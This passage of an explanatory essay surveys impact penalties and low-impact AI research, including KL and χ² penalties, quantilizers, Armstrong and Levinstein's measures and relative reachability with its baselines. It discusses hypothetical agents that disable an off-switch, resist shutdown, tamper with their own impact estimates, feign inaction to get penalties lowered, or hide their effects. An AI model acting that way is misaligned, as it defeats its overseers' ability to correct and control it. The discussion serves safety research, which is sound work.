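The policy that takes the disastrous action is the closest to the original under KL divergence but by far the most distant under χ² divergence. The χ² ranking seems better, and Kosoy's quantilal control, which penalises the single largest ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the original's, is stricter still.

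Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the objective and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the original policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/ρ) · (gain in the objective − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any gain in the objective above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. The catch is that designers have to know the correlation, and it may be impossible to make the lower limit positive.

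In their experiments, they trained agents on flawed objectives and measured the true reward. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
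| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage, and penalising states as well as actions helped most in glucose control and tomato watering. For a single-reply chatbot the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the last row compares only χ² with KL. The difference between χ² and KL there is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The table shows each method at its best penalty weight, which the researchers could find because they knew the true reward.

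Published training methods still use KL penalties on actions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls them a key ingredient of GRPO, a widely used method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for materials science, uses a KL penalty to prevent degraded language, format drift and "exploitative outputs". Such papers are weak evidence of what the largest AI companies do.

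Some KL penalties compare the model with a recent copy of itself rather than with a trusted starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty in its main experiments. Without it, GRPO training collapsed when rewards were sparse. This kind of penalty keeps each update small, but over many updates the model can still move any distance from where it started.

### Few bits for many samples

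*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, questions whether quantilizing a language model is worth the effort. Selecting from a thousand samples gives about ten bits of optimisation, and selecting from a million gives only 20. The author suspects that developers would get more from a larger model trained for longer. The author also sees no clear gain in safety, because harder selection favours answers that were improbable under the original model. Such an answer might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

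A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not safer than the generative model they sample from. On this view, they are useful when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, but those conditions exclude hard tasks such as curing cancer.

The commenter also suggested training a student model on the selected answers, so that the repeated sampling happens only during training. But the student would be another learned imitator, so the cap would hold only to the extent that it copied the selected answers accurately. Repeating the process would also multiply the caps, as quantilizing each step of a plan does.

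The commenter was more worried that the training distribution itself might not be safe. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the reward model ranks it highest, best-of-100 returns it about 63% of the time.

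## Low impact as resemblance to a world without the AI

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep an agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted source. Low-impact AI instead limits the agent's effect on the world. The agent may behave in ways no person would, as long as the world ends up much as it would have been without it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) tried to formalize this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They posted the paper online in 2017, and much of it develops forum posts that Armstrong had written since 2012.

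Their agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ is the penalty weight. The task score needs an upper limit, because otherwise a large enough success could pay for any amount of impact. Suppose u counts paperclips and μ is 100. A plan that makes 1,000 paperclips with an impact of 1 scores 900. A plan that turns whole countries into factories makes a trillion paperclips with an impact of a million, and scores almost a trillion. If u stops rising at 1,000 paperclips, the second plan scores about −100 million. The limit should also be easy to approach, so that the agent gains little from a drastic effort to collect the last fraction of a point.

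### A switch that might fail

The AI needs a baseline to measure its impact against, and Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which it never turned on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that it is blocked. The baseline is the AI's probability distribution over possible worlds given ¬X. A blocked signal is an ordinary physical event, so the AI can reason about it without imagining something impossible.

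The designers also put the AI in a sealed room, to hide whether it is on rather than to contain it. If outsiders could tell, their knowledge would make the world with the AI on differ from the world with it off, whatever the AI did.

If the AI failed to start, the operators would notice and try again. The AI would then be running in both worlds, and a takeover might count as no change because it would have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote and suggest designing the AI to ignore later attempts to start it. *Low impact* describes a similar problem with backups. If a second AI would do the whole job whenever the first one failed, each can regard its own impact as almost zero.

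Later researchers usually compare the agent with one that takes no action, as the literature review in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. This baseline differs slightly from a world without the AI, because even an idle robot can affect its surroundings by being there.

### Billions of coarse variables

The first measure of R describes the world by a long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. If V is one combination of values, then

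R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Here is an invented example with two variables, each with two values. Without the AI, all four combinations are equally likely.

| Shanghai index, Dhaka pressure | AI off | AI makes some paperclips | AI rigs the index | AI controls both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, high | 25% | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| Up, low | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Down, high | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
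| Down, low | 25% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| **R** | | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose that making some paperclips gives u = 0.9, each of the other two plans gives u = 1, and μ = 10. Making some paperclips then scores 0.8, rigging the index scores −1.5, and controlling both variables scores −6.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI makes some paperclips.

In practice, designers would need millions or billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only needs to estimate their probabilities. But the designers must leave out any variable that reveals too clearly whether the AI was switched on, such as the AI's own electricity use. The electricity use of the whole county might be safe to include.

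The formula works badly with many variables. With 30 two-valued variables, there are about a billion combinations. If all are equally likely and the AI rigs the stock index, the probability of each combination changes by only about one in a billion, so R is practically zero. Adding up the sizes of these changes avoids the problem, because half the total is 0.5 however many other variables there are. Armstrong used such a sum in his 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their formula could work.

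Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful AI could also take over the world and then set every listed variable to any value it chose. They intend the measure to stop the AI earlier, while it is still gaining power.

### The voter's breakfast

Every action eventually changes almost everything, because even moving a few atoms alters the weather, and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The consequence is large, but they argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

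The penalty R counts only effects that the AI can predict beforehand. If the AI estimates that Alice has a 50% chance of winning an election whether or not it makes breakfast, the election adds nothing to R. If it knows that serving apricots will make Alice win and serves them for that reason, her chance rises from 50% to 100%, and the penalty is large.

For this to work, the AI must estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit any of ten coasts, and any action by the AI reshuffles the weather. Each coast has a 10% chance of being hit whether or not the AI acts, so the difference is zero. An AI that estimated the difference between the two worlds directly would be 90% sure that the storm would hit a different coast, and would regard almost every action as disastrous.

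Lindner and colleagues found that the penalties in use by 2021 had this fault because they compared the agent's world with a single baseline state. In a chaotic environment, a large penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all. With a small weight, the agent acts, but the penalty can't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane the agent caused. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein had, and knew of no one who had yet built such a penalty.

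Using probabilities does not solve the problem for an AI that predicts extremely well. Suppose the AI can predict that apricots will elect Alice and biscuits will elect Bob, but can't tell which the voter would eat if it didn't cook, so it puts Alice's chance at 50% in that case. Cooking either breakfast moves her chance by 50 percentage points, and the AI can avoid the penalty only by not cooking. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the incentive to do nothing to grow with an agent's ability to predict. They advise against weakening that ability, because the agent needs it to avoid real side effects.

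Armstrong had seen the same behaviour as an advantage. In his 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he called it "a great security feature" that an AI smarter than its designers expected would tend to do nothing. Both views seem right, because inaction is usually a safe way to fail, but designers who want some work from the AI will respond by lowering the penalty weight.

*Low impact* raises the objection that counting only foreseeable effects may excuse too much. For example, an AI might release poison because it doesn't know who will be hurt. This objection is strong against a measure that tracks named individuals, but weaker against one that includes the total number of deaths, which the AI would expect to rise.

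Some predictable effects are also the wrong ones to count. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss an AI that foresees that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the measure has to reflect what people care about. Armstrong similarly argued in *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* (2021) that human values define which impacts are "large" or "dangerous". Rohin Shah replied that this is a weak conclusion, because any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values anyway.

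### Three other ways to measure the difference

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure asks how much it matters, for many different goals, whether the AI was on. For a large set of utility functions u′ and sets of background facts S,

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where E is the expected value. One of the functions might be 1 if Alice wins and 0 otherwise. If her chance is 50% with or without the AI, that function contributes nothing. The set should include roughly everything people might care about, and the paper suggests that the AI or another superintelligence could select it. The background facts need care. If one of them is that apricots make this voter favour Alice, the breakfast becomes predictably important again.

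A third measure treats an AI as low impact if nobody could later detect that it had existed. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably changed very little. The AI models a much more powerful reasoner examining the world in, say, 50 years. Such a reasoner might always find some trace if it had all the data, so the measure uses the fraction ρ of the data it needs before the evidence favours either the AI's existence or its non-existence by a factor of ten. A world-conquering AI might be obvious from a millionth of the data, while detecting one that made a few paperclips might require most of it.

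The formula as printed sets R equal to this fraction, which rewards the AI for being easy to detect. A penalty would have to reverse it, for example by using 1 − ρ. Using 1/ρ would be riskier because, as *Low impact* warns, if a penalty's denominator can approach zero, the agent may spend all its effort on tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

When Armstrong first proposed this measure, in *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* (2013), a commenter suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything. The reply was that the AI would have to recreate the art, buildings and people that would otherwise have existed, and catch the light that had already left the solar system. This makes a complete cover-up very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

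The last approach compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, the future is probably spread over many possibilities, whereas an AI that optimises the world would concentrate it on a few. But distributions with the same shape can describe very different worlds. If peace, recession and war have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% without the AI, and 10%, 20% and 70% with it, the two distributions are equally spread out, even though war has replaced peace as the most likely outcome.

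KL divergence fails here because it is infinite whether the AI is harmless or disastrous. The worlds in which the signal failed have zero probability given that the signal got through, so the ratio P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X) has a zero denominator for each of them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking for a bounded measure of divergence instead. Comparing only coarse variables that leave out the signal might also work.

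### Getting something useful out

A penalty on all differences also penalizes the benefits. Curing cancer would lower the death rate, and *Low impact* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer but kills people to keep the rate where it was. Even a small success can change a great deal if people hear about it, because the news could affect AI research, economic policy and philosophy.

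The simplest remedy exempts the AI's message, O, by assuming the same message in both worlds:

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

If the signal fails, a random process writes the message, so any message could appear without the AI. In the 2013 post, people need coordinates to aim a laser at a comet. The AI compares the world in which it supplied the right coordinates with one in which random noise happened to produce them. Humanity survives in both worlds, so the AI incurs no penalty for saving it. If the AI also escaped and seized resources, the consequences would appear only in the first world, and the AI would be penalized for them.

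This blocks every route to influence except the message. A few digits can probably do little harm, but a long text could manipulate its readers or contain dangerous instructions, and R would not count the results.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore also consider exempting a particular success from the low-impact requirement. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock has beaten all the others a year later, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The AI must have low impact given that announcement, so the world must resemble one in which the random pick succeeded. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,000, through ordinary business causes. If the AI made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, the world would look very different. The AI can therefore make success more likely, but only a kind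 of success that a lucky guess could have produced. Like a quantilizer, it selects from advice that a much simpler source could have given.

The scheme restricts the AI only in worlds where its pick succeeds, so an AI that is right 90% of the time is unrestricted in the other 10%. It also requires a success that could plausibly happen by chance. A random message will almost never contain a cure for cancer, and a world in which one did may be too strange to serve as a safe standard.

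### Two coordinates for one laser

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes divides a high-impact task between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to aim a laser at it. The first AI, Alice, supplies x, but its objective counts only worlds in which the second AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser will miss because it lacks a correct y, so giving the right x has little impact. Bob supplies y, and its objective counts only worlds in which Alice is off. If each AI fails to turn on one time in 1,000, both are on 99.8% of the time, and the laser then hits. The scheme deliberately exploits how several low-impact systems can together have a large effect.

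Alice does not need to believe that Bob is off, because she can be almost certain that he is on and still give no weight to worlds where he is on. Commenters on the first version, *High impact from low impact* (2015), overlooked this part of the design when they objected that a clever AI would see through the trick.

Other problems are harder to answer:

- If Alice and Bob are mobile robots and meet, each observes something that contradicts the only worlds it cares about, and their behaviour becomes undefined.
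- Alice might build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. Armstrong calls this a critical flaw in *High impact from low impact, continued* (2015). He suggests also requiring that a superintelligent observer of Alice's output could not tell that Bob's status mattered, but admits that the idea has holes.
- In the worlds Alice considers, the asteroid hits. One commenter imagines her running a Ponzi scheme that would collapse only after the impact, so that she counts none of the losses.
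- Responding to Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper, *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, Kosoy argued that if people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, a system that only solves mathematical problems would be enough. If the AI must work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate could exploit some unintended way of influencing the world.

Few tasks divide into parts that are useless separately, so the scheme would have limited use even if it worked. Armstrong and Levinstein wondered whether Alice could learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", in worlds without Bob and then apply them everywhere. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" fits those worlds equally well. That rule looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to exclude all rules like it.

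### Lowering the penalty weight

Designers might start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a step may go straight past the safe range. An invented example shows how:

| μ | Do nothing | Useful plan (u = 0.85, R = 0.1) | Dangerous plan (u = 1, R = 0.118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | **0** | −0.05 | −0.062 |
| 8.4 | 0 | **0.010** | 0.009 |
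| 8 | 0 | 0.050 | **0.056** |

The AI chooses the useful plan only if μ is between about 8.33 and 8.5. If designers lower μ from 9 to 8, the AI switches from doing nothing to choosing the dangerous plan. If the dangerous plan's R were slightly lower, at 0.117, no value of μ would make the AI choose the useful plan. If the dangerous plan's R were 1, any μ between about 0.17 and 8.5 would work.

The width of the safe range therefore depends on how well R separates the two plans. R may separate them poorly when people can see that the AI has acted, because the publicity alone can account for most of the impact of even a harmless plan. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the central failure of tuning μ, which is why they exempt particular outputs or successes.

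The designers might not notice that they had left the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may foresee long-term effects of its plan that people do not. Armstrong suggested in 2013 that an AI could deliberately do nothing so that its designers would lower the weight. Lindner and colleagues report that researchers often tune penalties by starting with a high weight and lowering it, and that other common tuning methods have the same flaw.

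*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees are useful when each violation does modest harm, but less reassuring when a single one could be catastrophic.

### An AI that can change its own estimates

Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about self-modification. An ordinary utility function scores outcomes, but R depends on probabilities that the AI itself calculates. If the AI altered its probability module to give the same answer for X and ¬X, R would be zero whatever the AI did.

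One argument is that an AI that wants low impact would not alter the module that estimates its impact, because it would foresee, using its present estimates, that the alteration leads to high impact. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured, because this depends on exactly how the programmers define the module. If the definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can change what is in the box. Changing how it processes data before the data reach the module might have the same effect. Armstrong and Levinstein add that agents tend to change any goal that is not a true utility function. Naiff and Goel think the incentive is stronger than in ordinary reward tampering, since a false estimate of impact also leaves the AI freer to pursue its task in the real world.

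Armstrong's 2013 post suggests defining the penalty by the module's exact code, so that altering the working copy would not change R. A commenter noted that this would also keep the penalty from pushing the AI towards inaction if the AI later learned to predict chaotic events, because the old module still could not predict them. But the penalty would also leave out any harm that only the improved AI could foresee.

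## Relative reachability: penalising lost options

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to compare billions of facts about two possible worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that a computer can calculate exactly in a small simulated world. It penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise be. An agent that moves a vase to a shelf gets almost no penalty, but one that breaks it is penalised for ruling out every future in which the vase is whole.

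At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state that results from action a, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and λ is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, because each can cause its own kind of bad behaviour.

### A vase in three states

The reachability of state y from state x depends on how many steps, N, the agent needs to get there by the best route:

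R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ.

Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y.

The "max" means that only losses count. The agent gets no credit for making some other state easier to reach.

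Suppose a vase can stand on a table, stand on a shelf or lie in pieces. The agent can move it between the table and the shelf in one step, and can break it in one step from either place, but cannot repair it. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays on the table. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | Baseline (on the table) | After moving it to the shelf | After breaking it |
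|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| In pieces | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **0.033** | **0.633** |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 19 times the penalty for moving it. The robot with the box could gain two points by going through the vase. If the penalty applies once and λ is 10, breaking the vase subtracts 6.3 points, so the robot goes around.

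If the agent could glue the vase together in a few steps, the penalty for breaking it would be smaller but still above zero, because reaching a state with an intact vase would take more steps than before. With γ = 1, only permanent losses are penalised, so moving the vase is not penalised.

A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. If the agent is only penalised for breaking them, it will do so when the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

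### The second vase

A simpler deviation measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state: d = 1 − R(s; s′). Once the agent has done something irreversible, the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so further damage adds nothing to it. For example, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking another.

Relative reachability does penalise breaking the second vase. Two vases, each whole or broken, have four possible combinations. Breaking one vase leaves two combinations reachable, and breaking both leaves one, so with γ = 1 the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75.

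The penalty for each additional vase shrinks quickly, however. Each broken vase halves the number of combinations that remain, so the first adds a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001. An agent that had broken nine vases would have little incentive to avoid breaking a tenth. The designer could avoid this by measuring the reachability of groups of states, such as all the states in which the seventh vase is whole. Breaking any vase would then add the same penalty. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna mentioned groups of states as a possible extension.

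Unreachability also fails when the task requires an irreversible action. In the Box world, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact starting state because it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for the corner, because pushing the box there rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

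### Other people's sushi

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt towards a customer, who will eat it. The agent has to reach a square elsewhere in the room, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi.

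When the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable. If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the agent is penalised for this loss as if it had destroyed the dish itself, so it knocks the sushi off the belt to keep it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Krakovna warned after the AXRP interview that a more capable agent with the same incentive might seek control of its environment to stop people from eliminating options.

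The usual remedy is the inaction baseline, the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for it.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline has a different flaw, which appears in another small world. A vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

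In the inaction baseline, nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks. Once the agent has saved it, the actual state differs from the baseline for the rest of the episode. If breaking the rescued vase would take three steps and γ = 0.99, the reachability of the broken state is 0.970, compared with 1 in the baseline, where the vase is already broken. Averaged over three states of the vase (on the belt, off the belt and broken), the penalty is about 0.01 at every step.

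That is tiny, but the agent can avoid it without giving up any points. The agent gets the 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and keeps them whatever happens next. So it saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, which here means undoing what the designer wanted.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. At each step, it compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it incurs one penalty for the difference. From then on, the vase stays safely beside the belt if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

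This baseline needs an addition to handle delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent would never receive a penalty. At each step, the agent therefore simulates two futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts with its last action and the other with doing nothing instead, and the agent stays idle afterwards in both. The penalty compares the reachability of states along the two futures, giving later steps less weight. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent drops it, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it lets go.

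### Results for each pairing

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. They also tested attainable utility, a related measure based on how well the agent could pursue other goals. Each result is an average over 20 runs. The table lists the worlds in which the agent misbehaved. "Belt" is the world with the vase on the conveyor belt.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
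|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γ = 0.99 | Box | Box, Belt | Box |
| Unreachability, γ = 1 | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | Sushi | Belt | None |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Sushi | None | None |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, gains also penalised | Sushi | Belt | None |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sushi | Belt (some of the time) | None |
| Attainable utility, gains also penalised | Sushi | Belt | None |

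The stepwise baseline did well with both finer measures. Relative reachability with γ = 1 also did well with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so creates no penalty for the agent to offset.

According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an AI Alignment Forum post about the work, unreachability with the starting state as its baseline passed the Sushi test only because the penalty couldn't influence what the agent did to the sushi. The starting state is never reachable in that world, so the penalty is always at its maximum.

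These results are a best case. For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, which the agent could not see. A designer who could measure true performance in the real world would have much less need for an impact penalty.

A further test showed a drawback of penalising only lost options. In this test, an operator will switch the agent off before it reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gained options left it alone. This is probably because staying on gives an agent more options than it would otherwise have had, and a penalty on losses doesn't count that gain. But penalising gains also discourages the agent from making desirable improvements.

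### The open door

The 2018 paper treats offsetting as a fault, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where people want it. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should offset the effect of opening the door by closing it on the way out.

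Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 6.3 points, as before, and closing the door takes one step, which loses the agent one point. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 6.3 points when it opens the door, because the rollout from that moment predicts the broken vase. Closing the door later does not restore those points. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default future, so letting the vase break adds no further penalty. Closing the door would bring the total loss to at least 7.3 points, so the agent leaves it open. If the agent is instead compared with a world in which it never opened the door, closing it loses one point and avoids the 6.3-point penalty.

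Krakovna gives a more alarming example in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). An agent accelerates a car on a straight road, and the car will keep its speed if the agent then does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the agent has no reason to brake. Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. It treats the same collision as damage before the car speeds up and as normal a moment later.

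Saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task, so people want that effect to last, but opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. The stepwise baseline discourages undoing either effect, while the inaction baseline allows undoing both.

Naiff and Goel suggest that undoing a recent effect is often harmless or useful, but undoing an old one can do serious damage because other people may have made decisions based on it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows the same problem on a small scale in software experiments. A program edited a file, and the researchers tested ways of undoing the edit after someone else had worked on the same file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original perfectly but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and did not go ahead when the edits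 overlapped.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Measuring lost options seemed to work, but Krakovna and colleagues wanted a better reason to do it. In their 2020 paper, they argued that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. A broken vase is a problem if someone will want to put flowers in it, but not if nobody will ever use the room again.

They therefore reward the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. Each later task is to reach a state of the world chosen uniformly at random. If the agent would need N steps to reach that state, the task is worth γᴺ. When its current task ends, the agent earns the average of these values. At each earlier step, it earns the average multiplied by 1 − γ, which represents the chance that the current task stops there.

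On its own, this reward leads to interference, because the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking the sushi from the customer. The researchers add an imaginary reference agent, which starts the later task from the inaction baseline. The real agent earns the reward only once both have reached the target. If the reference agent needs N′ steps, the task is worth

γ^max(N, N′).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the later task is to put the vase on a shelf, which would take the agent two steps and the reference agent three. The task is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, but nothing if the agent has broken the vase. If the later task requires the sushi, the reference agent can't complete it because the customer has eaten the sushi. The agent earns nothing for this task even if it has saved the sushi, so it has no reason to interfere.

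In a world without chance events, this reward produces the same behaviour as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The researchers also formally define an incentive to interfere: an agent has one if, with no task to do, it could earn more by departing from the baseline policy. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance events. Since max(N, N′) is never less than N′, no behaviour can earn more than copying the reference agent.

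The argument fails when events are random. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, and the method simulates the real and reference agents separately. If the real agent stays idle, the vase survives in both simulations 81% of the time. If it guards the vase from the visitor, the figure rises to 90%, so it has a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the agent's outcome with what this particular visitor would have done otherwise. They could do this in a simulation by using the same random numbers for both agents, but they don't know how to do it in the real world. This comparison also conflicts with Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to compare probabilities, which was meant to keep agents from taking the weather into account.

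The experiments covered five small worlds. In this Vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path. In the two Coin worlds, boxes block the way to two or three coins, and a hasty agent gets the boxes stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects for the other worlds.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
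|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a baseline made no mistakes in the four worlds where the researchers could run it. They also chose its weight more realistically than in 2018, using the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward. But none of the five worlds contained the open door or the conveyor-belt vase, so only the argument, not these results, supports the inaction baseline over the stepwise one.

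Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, put the idea on a more general footing. In their model, the agent doesn't yet know the true objective, and at each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals it. Until then, the best policy is the one that maximises the long-run total of

(1 − p) · (average reward of s) + p · (average value the agent could still achieve from s),

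where both averages cover all the objectives the agent considers possible. The future-tasks method is approximately a special case. The theorem is a good argument for keeping options open, but it gives less support to the baseline. What would have happened if the agent had done nothing doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so subtracting it changes none of the agent's choices. An agent that followed this formula could still take the sushi. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

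### Rewarding a finished task

If designers go back to the inaction baseline, they need another way to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose changing the task reward so that the agent earns a point for every step the vase is intact, instead of 50 points for lifting it. The agent would then lose future points if it let the vase break. They argue that it is fair to ask this of designers, who must know what counts as success even if they can't list every side effect.

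Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The states that follow a completed task can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no single point of completion, because the agent earns reward bit by bit as it works.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

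The third objection seems the most serious, since it means that an agent has a motive to resist control even after finishing a harmless job. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised another difficulty. Curing cancer is meant to let people live longer and do things they otherwise could not have done. All of these consequences differ from the inaction baseline, and no designer could list them in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

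In a forum post, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the vase comes off the belt, the baseline would be a vase that stays off. After the agent opens the door, the baseline would still be the closed door, because opening it earns nothing. This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram of the task. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. They do not know how to extend this to tasks without a clear goal.

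Despite the open-door problem, some later work keeps the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it doesn't penalise the same action several times and assigns no penalty to doing nothing.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash within seconds if it stopped acting. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that this makes the stepwise baseline far too lenient. The default future always contains a wreck, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats.

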